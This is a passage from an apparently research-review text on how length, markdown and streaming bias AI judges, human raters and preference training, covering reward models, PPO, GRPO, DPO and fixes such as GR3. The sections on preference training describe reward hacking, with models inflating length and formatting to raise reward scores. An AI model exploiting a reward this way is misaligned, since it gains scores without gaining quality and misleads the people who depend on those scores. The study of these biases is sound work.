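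The human rate also varied by language. Annotators favored the longer answer 53.9% of the time in English and 77.0% in Hindi, where they slightly exceeded the judges. The languages also differed in their tasks, their annotators and the models that wrote the answers, so language itself may explain little of the variation. How far a judge exceeds the human rate therefore depends partly on whose preferences serve as the reference. A single annotator gave each verdict, which was later reviewed, so the study can't show how much annotators disagreed with one another. Mikhailov and colleagues also caution that length and content vary together in their pairs. A judge may exceed the human rate because it favors length itself or because it gives more weight to additional detail than the annotators did.

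### Lists, bold text and other formatting

Formatting is easier than length to change without altering the content, because an editor can remove an answer's headings and bullets and keep nearly every word. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emoji in GPT-4, leading reward models and human evaluators, so an AI judge's preference for lists may match that of its users.

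Soumik's markdown pairs suggest that some judges prefer markdown much more than people do. Every judge except Llama favored markdown more strongly than length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means it chose the markdown version in at least 76% of pairs. Each version appeared in both positions, so order doesn't explain the result. Two annotators judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two annotators are too few to show how readers in general feel about markdown, but the difference is large. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but both still strongly preferred markdown.

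Bharadwaj and colleagues got a somewhat different result for lists. Their models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, much more often than they preferred the wordier answer. But reward models also came closest to people on this feature, disagreeing with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, so people must have liked most of the lists too. The questions may explain the difference from Soumik's annotators. The answer to a short question such as "What are the benefits of exercise?" is naturally a list, while an explanation or an argument may lose something when a model breaks it into bullets.

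AI judges differ in whether length or formatting misleads them more. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, attractive formatting on the worse answer overturned 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, twice as many as added length did. For OpenAI's o4-mini, formatting overturned 13.7% and added length overturned 30.5%. A researcher who has checked a judge for verbosity bias therefore can't assume that headings and bold text won't affect its verdicts.

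### What judges weigh when style and substance conflict

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) argues that AI judges often give more weight to style than to factuality and safety.

Asking about truthfulness and safety separately may not keep presentation from influencing AI judges. In results from Mikhailov and colleagues, judges favored the longer answer more often than people did, by 6.2 points on both truthfulness and safety, compared with 3.2 on overall quality and 1.4 on relevance. Ties may be part of the reason. Human annotators called a tie on 72.4% of truthfulness judgments and 94.6% of safety judgments, while the judges named winners much more often. When a judge picks the more truthful of two accurate answers, it may choose the longer one because it looks better supported.

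In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how style and substance affect AI judges' scores, using research proposals instead of chat answers. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write controlled variants of 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers. Some variants changed only the presentation, making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing support for the idea, introducing a flaw or adding information. AI judges scored each version separately for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Two annotators checked a sample and found that 92.5% of the wordier versions kept the original substance and 90% kept the same perceived quality.

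For four general-purpose judges, changing the style shifted scores by an average of 0.57 points relative to a plain paraphrase. The effect was largest for clarity, at 1.19 points. That is not obviously a bias, since a wordy proposal may be less clear. The 0.70-point shift in feasibility is more worrying, because grand or confident language doesn't make an experiment easier to run. The measure ignores the direction of each shift, so it can't show whether the judges rewarded or penalized the wordier versions. It also picks up random variation in a judge's scores.

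The comparisons of substance are easier to interpret. The same judges scored the stronger idea higher in only 50.4% of pairs, and in 55.4% when the strong idea was in plain language and the weak one in persuasive language. Equal scores count as failures, so these rates are better than a coin toss, but they show that the judges often missed or ignored a difference in substance. This would matter in practice if ideas were selected by score. Ji and colleagues found that restyling changed 4.6% of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top thirty.

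Their results also show that a low bias score doesn't make a judge accurate. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, barely changed its scores in response to style when it had a fixed set of background literature to consult. But it gave almost everything the same score, so it never scored the stronger idea in a pair higher. Prompting judges to consider how style might be influencing them didn't reduce the average effect of style, which was 0.58 points with the prompt. Using a separate model to identify the style of each text and warn the judge reduced the effect only to 0.50, but raised the rate at which judges recognized the stronger idea to 75.9%. This separate model was trained for the task.

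### Whether newer judges are less biased

The best evidence that judges have improved comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran the same tests on several generations of judges. The table lists the judges in rough order of release and shows how often added length or formatting turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Judge | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 42.2% |
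| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% |

Every model released after GPT-3.5-Turbo was less sensitive to length than it was, most by a wide margin. Among these later models, release date is a poor predictor of sensitivity to length or formatting. Qwen3-8B was slightly more sensitive to length than the older Qwen2.5-7B but about half as sensitive to formatting. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning may contribute, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning, was less sensitive to length than either DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini. Size and general ability could explain as much of the improvement. Training a model specifically to judge does not guarantee low sensitivity to length. Auto-J-13B, which was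 trained this way, lost 73.8% of its correct verdicts when length favored the worse answer.

Newer judges also aren't consistently closer to people in their preference for length. In the data from Mikhailov and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B exceeded the human preference by 8.9 points and the later Qwen3-32B by only 2.2. For Meta's models, the gap grew from 6.2 points with Llama 3.1 70B to 9.9 with Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 favored longer answers 4.4 points less often than people did in English, but 12.4 points more often in Spanish and 9.3 points more often in Urdu. There is little sign of progress on formatting. GPT-4o was close to neutral on Soumik's markdown pairs, while the more recent Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had strong preferences.

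Claude Sonnet 4's length preference varied with the experiment. It leaned slightly toward the shorter answer when the only difference was padding, but on ordinary pairs it favored the longer answer more often than people did, by 9.4 points in English. A judge may dislike filler and still value extra information more than readers do, which would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 Turbo rejected repetition but preferred detailed answers. This explanation is only plausible, because the prompts and questions differed between the two studies. If it is right, better judges may be losing their preference for length itself while still favoring detail, and a test that uses only padding would miss the preference for detail.

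The newest judges in these experiments, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3.5, are several releases old, so the published results don't show how biased a current model is. A developer who wants to use a current model to compare two versions would do better to test it on padded pairs, on markdown and prose versions of the same answers, and on a sample of ordinary pairs that people have also judged.

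## What people reward in an answer

Whether an AI judge's preference for long or formatted answers counts as a bias depends partly on whether readers share it. We can't tell from ordinary votes whether they do, because any two answers differ in many ways at once. Studies that give every rater answers to the same prompt are more informative, and a few also keep the text of those answers nearly or exactly the same.

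### Deliberately flawed answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how much people mind different faults in an answer. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 answer each one in twelve ways. Six versions had about 100 words. One was correct, three had factual errors of increasing severity, and two imitated English learners who make spelling or grammatical mistakes. The other six varied in the same way but had about 50 words. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had failed to make the requested mistakes. The major errors were obvious. One answer to a question about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

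A group of 377 American crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. A second group of 20 people, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji call this second group experts, although its members had no special knowledge of the questions' subjects. The table gives the Elo ratings, which start at 1,000.

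| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

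Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 121 points, while adding three major errors lowered it by only 66. By the Elo formula, the full correct answer should beat the short one about 67% of the time and the one with major errors about 59% of the time. The crowd therefore rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. It also rated long answers with major errors above answers with grammatical mistakes, but by just 10 points, which is practically a tie (an expected win rate of 51%). Short answers with one minor error were rated 32 points above short answers with none, so gaps of this size may be noise.

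The experts cared much more about facts. Major errors lowered an answer's score by 270 points with them, putting it well below both the short correct answer and the one with bad grammar. But they liked brevity no better than the crowd did, since halving a correct answer lowered its score by 133 points. These figures are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons. On the comparisons that both groups judged, the experts and the crowd agreed little more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

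A longer answer can cover more, so preferring 100 words to 50 isn't necessarily a mistake. Rating the longer answer as more accurate is harder to defend when neither contains an error. Wu and Aji also had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowd scored short correct answers 93 points below long correct ones, and the experts scored them 140 points below. Length seems to have influenced these accuracy judgments, much as it did for the AI judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested. Separate questions did little to make the crowd check facts, since the crowd gave short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955.

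### Stated priorities and actual ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzes ordinary answers, rather than ones made for the study as in Wu and Aji's work. The answers come from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important they found qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety, then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of every conversation, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

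Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were rough measures of the qualities in the survey. For example, similarity in meaning between the answer and the prompt stood in for helpfulness, and the number of phrases that introduce a viewpoint stood in for diversity of views. The other five covered things the survey hadn't asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. They then fitted a regression of this form:

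rating = conversation effect + model effect + position effect + sum of (weight × feature)

The conversation effect accounts for everything the answers to one person's prompt have in common, such as a difficult question or a generous rater. The model effect accounts for each model's average advantage. The remaining variation shows whether people gave higher scores to answers that had more of a feature than the alternatives on the same screen.

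Length had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length, relative to the other answers in the conversation, was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, lists and headings with 1.93, and coherence with 1.58, while refusal language was associated with a decrease of 2.14. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at an average of 80.5 out of 100.

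The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven measures of surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. The five features, which nobody had listed as a priority, were thus at least as strongly tied to ratings as the measures of qualities people said they wanted.

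That comparison depends heavily on how good the measures are, and some were poor. The measure for factual and informative answers counted numbers and capitalized words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual and informative participants found an answer. Length predicted that impression better. A measure based on fact-checking might have had a larger weight than length, and it might have reduced the weight on length if longer answers contained more correct information.

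The answers were also very short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. An extra sentence is more likely to be useful in an answer of that length than in one of 600 words, so the weight on length may not apply to current models. Later in each conversation, participants chose between two samples from a single model, so differences in ability between models can't explain those results. Length still predicted higher ratings, but its weight was only 1.84 points.

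Participants brought up length on their own in the feedback they wrote after a conversation. Chen and colleagues used text rules to find explicit requests, and detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter answers from 7%. The rules missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

These requests predicted how people rated answers. The length weight was 0.78 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the balance of requests for shorter answers over longer ones in a participant's other conversations. At the extreme, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a weight 6.16 points lower than someone with no such leaning, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. Few people asked so consistently. The link also held, at 3.50 points, when Chen and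 colleagues used only feedback from earlier conversations, which the answers being rated couldn't have prompted.

Part of the length effect looks like a preference that people know they have, because their own requests predicted how much they rewarded length. That would be unlikely if length influenced ratings only by fooling them. Their survey responses were much less informative about this preference. Which of the seven qualities a participant ranked highest did not detectably predict that person's length weight.

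### Rewritten answers and human raters

PRISM is observational, so longer answers may have scored well because they were better in ways the twelve features did not capture. Randomized trials of length and markdown would address this most directly. Li and colleagues hoped in 2024 to run such trials, but Arena does not appear to have published any results. The nearest substitutes are smaller experiments in which recruited raters compared rewritten answers.

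In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues on wordy and concise rewrites, the majority of the three human raters preferred the wordier version only 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. People chose the list version about as often as the reward models did, so with the content held roughly fixed, people liked list formatting but disliked added words.

Raters' dislike of added words seems to contradict PRISM, where longer answers scored higher. The most likely explanation is that models usually include more information when they write a longer answer, but mostly add words when they lengthen a finished one. The instructions may also have contributed, because raters had to pay close attention to content and formatting and justify every choice in writing, which few arena visitors would do unprompted. Some of the longer rewrites were also stilted, so raters may have objected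 to the prose rather than its length.

The raters often disagreed about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on the length pairs that produced a clear majority, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. This means the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of those pairs. For lists, agreement was 80.7%, which means they were unanimous on about 42%.

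Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, changed length differently, by having a model write a new answer. Their main study covered 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analyzing a contract or preparing questions for jurors. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as precision and depth of analysis. Practicing lawyers preferred the answer written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to either quality or length.

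Twelve of the lawyers therefore returned to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the length difference reversed. Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one at this length:

new length = 2 × length of the excellent answer − old length of the weaker answer

The new weaker answers were longer than the excellent ones by roughly as many words as the original weaker answers had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer would have about 2,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

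To divide the original advantage between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. With L for the part associated with length and Q for the rest, in percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 57% for the share that remains after removing length.

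Yang and colleagues don't treat all of L as bias, because the new answers were fresh drafts rather than padded copies. A weaker answer with twice the space may have covered legal points that the first draft left out. But some details suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. In the original study, they took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, which leaves little time to read two long legal documents closely, although each document came up in two comparisons. A larger gap in length also didn't make them more likely to choose the longer answer. The higher-quality answer won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. That would fit lawyers who noticed which document was longer but paid little attention to the size of the gap.

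Together, the two experiments suggest that people reward a longer answer when it adds material, but not when it only uses more words to say the same thing. If so, a regression on ordinary votes will overstate how much a developer could gain from padding alone.

### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Rewriting an answer always risks changing its content. A cost-saving measure that compar:IA, the French government's arena, introduced in March 2026 happened to allow a comparison without rewriting. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), who also reanalyzed PRISM, used data from this measure.

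The site began to store models' answers to opening prompts. When a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one, which streamed onto the screen as usual. The developers had meant replays to appear gradually too, but a bug cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of prompts.

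The draw randomly determined how each answer appeared. It covered 11,699 answers, 65% of them replays, and the analysis of votes used the 1,005 that weren't ties. Among answers to the same prompt, being a replay lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. Replays won 22% of non-tied votes against streamed answers.

A streamed answer was a new sample from the model, so its wording could differ from that of a replay. To rule out differences in wording, Chen and colleagues also compared votes on the same text when it first streamed and when the site later replayed it all at once. The 265 texts with decisive votes in both conditions won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. This comparison isn't fully randomized, because a text always streamed before the site could replay it, and some of the streamed appearances fell outside the lottery.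 But a typical replay came less than an hour after the streamed version, and the difference of about 27 points is close to the lottery's estimate, which differences between visitors can't explain.

The words and their layout were the same in both showings, so the experiment can't measure the effect of length or markdown. It does show that presentation alone can change votes, because a better text can't explain the higher win rate. The win rate rose from 29% to 57%, a large shift of about 1.18 in log-odds, or roughly 200 points on Arena's scale. In ordinary votes on the same site, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often, around half the effect of streaming.

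Visitors also explained their votes in terms of content. They were 23 percentage points less likely to label the same text "complete" when it appeared all at once than when it was streamed. They were also 12 points more likely to label it "superficial" and 7 points more likely to label it "incorrect". Visitors attach these labels when they vote and may choose them to justify the vote. Either way, a voter's statement that the winning answer was more complete or more accurate is weak evidence that content decided the vote, including when that answer was longer or better formatted.

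It is unclear why streaming helps. Visitors may give credit for work they can watch, or they may find text easier to follow as it unfolds, and we can't tell which from the votes. Time on screen doesn't seem to be the reason. In a separate analysis of 80,205 votes between streamed answers, Chen and colleagues used congestion at the model providers, which slowed some answers regardless of their content. They estimated that doubling the waiting time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Long answers take longer to stream, so this result also makes it unlikely that people prefer them mainly because of the longer wait.

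The size of the streaming effect may be specific to this setting. The site could replay an answer only if a visitor repeated a prompt, so many of the prompts were stock questions such as the capital of France, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of eligible answers. The penalty also applied to longer answers. It was 48 points for answers of over 1,500 characters and 19 points for those of under 300, though the estimate for short answers is imprecise.

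### How much voters differ

All these results are averages over raters, who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for such differences in a public set of early Arena votes. Of the 13,383 users in the set, 115 had cast at least 25 votes. The paper ranked up to 20 models separately for each of these 115 users and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes.

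Individual users' rankings of the models had little in common with the overall ranking. With Elo ratings, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. With Bradley-Terry strengths, it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users choosing a model.

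The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A user who has cast 25 votes across all 20 models has seen each one only two or three times on average. A personal ranking from so few votes would differ a lot from the overall one even if every user had identical tastes. The Bradley-Terry method is especially unreliable here, because it gives an extremely high estimated strength to a model that has won its only two battles. The same votes give 0.43 with one method and 0.04 with the other, which also suggests an estimation problem. A fairer baseline than a perfect match would be the correlation for simulated users who share the overall preferences and cast equally few votes.

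Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and writing style of a user's prompts helped predict that user's ratings of the models. Compared with guessing the average ratings, this reduced prediction error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. But they tested only 18 users and chose the prediction models by their performance on those same users, so the improvement is probably overstated. "Style" also means how people write their prompts, so the result doesn't show whether users differ in their taste for long or formatted answers.

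PRISM offers better evidence on that point. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed it, separating lasting differences between people from variation between one person's conversations. The average weight on length was 0.23, in standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would consistently give longer answers lower scores. A single length coefficient, such as the one in Arena's style control, averages over these differences. A new model version that writes longer answers could therefore win the overall vote and still be worse for a minority of users.

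That minority is hard to identify from its votes. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's length weight separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two estimates were almost unrelated. Personal information of any kind improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average rater improved them by 1.11 points.

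## What preference training does to answer length

People and AI judges tend to favor longer answers, but often only slightly, and people seem to dislike padding. Models trained on their judgments can still end up writing answers twice as long. Training favors whatever answers the reward model scores highest, even if they are longer than judges typically like, so a small preference for length in the data can become much larger during training.

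### How a slight preference grows

Singhal, Xu and colleagues followed this process in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), using three datasets and an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, with the more upvoted answer labeled as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies by a language model that was prompted to be helpful in one reply and unhelpful in the other, so the labels come from the prompts rather than from a judge.

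The preferred answer was the longer one in a modest majority of pairs: 55.7% for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD.

The reward models relied on length much more than those figures suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how the scores for each training pair changed over several passes through the data. For most pairs the two scores stayed close, so the reward model had learned little about which answer was better. When the scores were clearly different, the longer answer usually had the higher one, both in pairs the model ranked correctly and in pairs it ranked incorrectly. Length is much easier to detect than a factual error, so a reward model that can't judge the content of most pairs can still improve its predictions by learning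 to favor length.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies this preference. With the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, a model's answers to some prompt average 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 30. The judges are nearly indifferent to length and choose an answer that is 30 tokens longer 56% of the time. That is 0.24 in log-odds, so an accurate reward model would add about 0.008 to the score for each extra token. If lengths follow a bell curve, the formula moves their average by 0.008 × 30² / β. With β at 1, answers grow by about 7 tokens. With β at 0.1, they grow by about 72 tokens, although the judges' preference is no stronger than before.

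Real training usually stops short of this ideal result, but the reward model's scores may become less reliable as training proceeds. In the example, the new average of 172 tokens is 2.4 standard deviations above the old one, so the reward model has seen few answers of that length.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how models exploit flawed rewards. They include verbosity and formatting in what they call "survivor features". A reward model reduces many human criteria to a single number, and these features still affect that number when subtler ones no longer do. They are also easier to produce than better reasoning, so models tend to learn them first in training.

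### How much of the early gains came from length

After training with PPO, the models in the 2023 experiments wrote longer answers on all three datasets and received higher scores from their reward models. To measure how much of the score increase would remain at equal length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. They compared the average scores within each bucket, then averaged the differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket. If training had only moved answers from the 100-token bucket to the 200-token bucket, without raising the scores in either, the result would be zero.

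| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain came from writing longer answers. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the maximum length, so the model could gain less by lengthening them. Stack's technical questions may also give a reward model more to learn than length.

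The 2% is imprecise because few of the WebGPT answers after training were as short as the answers before it, which left little to compare in most buckets. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. These percentages describe gains in the reward model's score, not in quality as a reader would see it. If the longer answers contained useful information that the reward model recognized, the method would still attribute that part of the gain to length.

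Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model altogether and trained with a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when an answer has the target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. A simulated panel of AI judges compared the trained models' answers with the starting models' answers on 500 prompts per dataset. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while the model trained with standard PPO did so in 58%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

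Another comparison makes it unlikely that the judges were simply rewarding longer answers. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the length-only model averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. Removing the drift penalty made the length-only model's answers longer but lowered its win rate from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

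Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. If that's right, a reward that measures only length can lead to content that the judges consider better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the gains from PPO were an illusion, but stronger evidence that the reward models were poor, since they had learned little of value from thousands of comparisons that a word count couldn't provide.

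Some of the extra length was unnecessary. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the WebGPT rewards using their recent average and spread, a common way to stabilize training, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. But none of their changes to PPO worked on every dataset, and a direct length penalty often stopped the reward from improving.

Balancing the data also had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until preferred answers were shorter as often as they were longer, and by the same amounts. On Stack, the final model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons against the standard PPO model. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing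 doesn't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length.

### Length inflation and reward rescaling in 2026

The effect persists in models and reward models stronger than those of 2023. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with standard GRPO, using prompts from Arena and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They tested these models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge. They also trained both models with their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3).

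| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B with GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

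GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto but doubled the length of its answers. GR3 raised the score slightly more while keeping the length almost constant. GRPO nearly tripled the length of a smaller model's answers on AlpacaEval, and that model's score fell.

The most common way to discourage long answers is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as a fixed amount per token. A model can then raise its reward by shortening an answer without improving it, and shortening a useless answer raises the reward as much as shortening an excellent one. Li, Lou and colleagues found that, at every penalty strength they tried, training quickly shortened the answers and performance on the task fell sharply.

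GR3 multiplies the reward instead:

rescaled reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

The average covers the group of answers that the model has just written to the same prompt, so answers can be longer when the question needs it without losing more of their reward. With α at 0.33, the value in the experiments, an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward and one of half that length keeps about 86%. Halving the length from the average therefore adds more for a good answer than for a poor one, 0.096 if the reward before the penalty is 0.9 but only 0.011 if it is 0.1.

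The penalty must not be so strong that a good answer of ordinary length scores below the group's average, because GRPO would then train the model to avoid it. Li, Lou and colleagues test for this early in training and choose the largest α that almost always passes the test. With α at 1, the answers became much shorter but improved little. With the chosen value, they first grew longer, then shortened as the gains leveled off.

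Multiplying the reward doesn't always keep the model from learning to favor short answers. It protects quality only when the answers in a group differ in quality, because GRPO divides the differences in a group by their spread. If every answer in a group had the same low reward, the division would cancel that reward out and only length would distinguish the answers.

The GR3 version of Qwen3-8B gained 15.6 points over the original with answers only seven tokens longer, so greater length can't explain the gain. Formatting or tone could still explain part of it. The GRPO version gained 13.4 points with answers 1,172 tokens longer, but the GR3 result suggests that the extra length was evidently unnecessary for a gain of that size.

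### Longer answers without a reward model

DPO can lengthen a model's answers even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with a small model, Pythia 2.8B, on two human preference datasets. In one, a set of conversations with an assistant, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the other, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. They were longer still when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker.

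Even without a separate reward model, DPO implies a score for every answer:

implied score = β × log(new probability / starting probability)

Park and colleagues calculated this score for the original pairs and for answers that the trained models wrote. The score had little or no relationship to length on the original pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the models' own answers. A developer who looked for length bias only in the training data would have missed most of it.

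Within the first tenth of the first pass through the conversation data, answers almost doubled in length. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while the length continued to grow. Park and colleagues think the model quickly learned that longer answers are rewarded and then failed to learn subtler things from the data.

They tested this with a version of DPO that adds a length term to the difference between the two answers' implied scores:

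α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

When the preferred answer is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the model less. The pair changes the model more when the preferred answer is shorter, because length can't be the reason for the preference. On the conversation data, this version kept improving throughout training and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Compared with ordinary DPO models of similar length, win rates improved by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so its bias can't explain why the shorter ones did better.

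Part of the growth may come from DPO itself rather than the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the training objective is sensitive to length. DPO compares the log-probabilities of whole answers, and each is a sum over tokens, so training can change more terms in a longer answer. A modified objective that reduces this dependence shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance. If the argument is right, even perfectly balanced data would not prevent length inflation.

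### A few hundred pairs can create a formatting preference

Length differs in nearly every pair of answers, so a reward model has many chances to learn about it. Bold text and lists are less common, but a reward model can learn to favor them from very few examples. In one experiment, *From Lists to Emojis* removed answers with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and then added a small number of artificial pairs. The two answers in each pair were identical except that one had the formatting, and the label always favored the formatted one.

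Each reward model scored 200 further pairs that differed only in formatting, where an unbiased model should favor each version about half the time. The reward model trained without artificial pairs favored lists in 51% of cases. That rose to 71.5% when artificial list pairs made up 0.14% of the training data, or roughly 100 pairs, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. Training with 0.7% bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

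So few artificial pairs are probably enough because they are easy to learn from. Formatting is the only possible reason for the preference in these pairs, and no other pairs in the data contradict it. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, which makes the reason for the preference unclear. Real data rarely contain examples as clean as the artificial pairs, so the experiment shows how few pairs can create a bias, but not how existing reward models acquired theirs.

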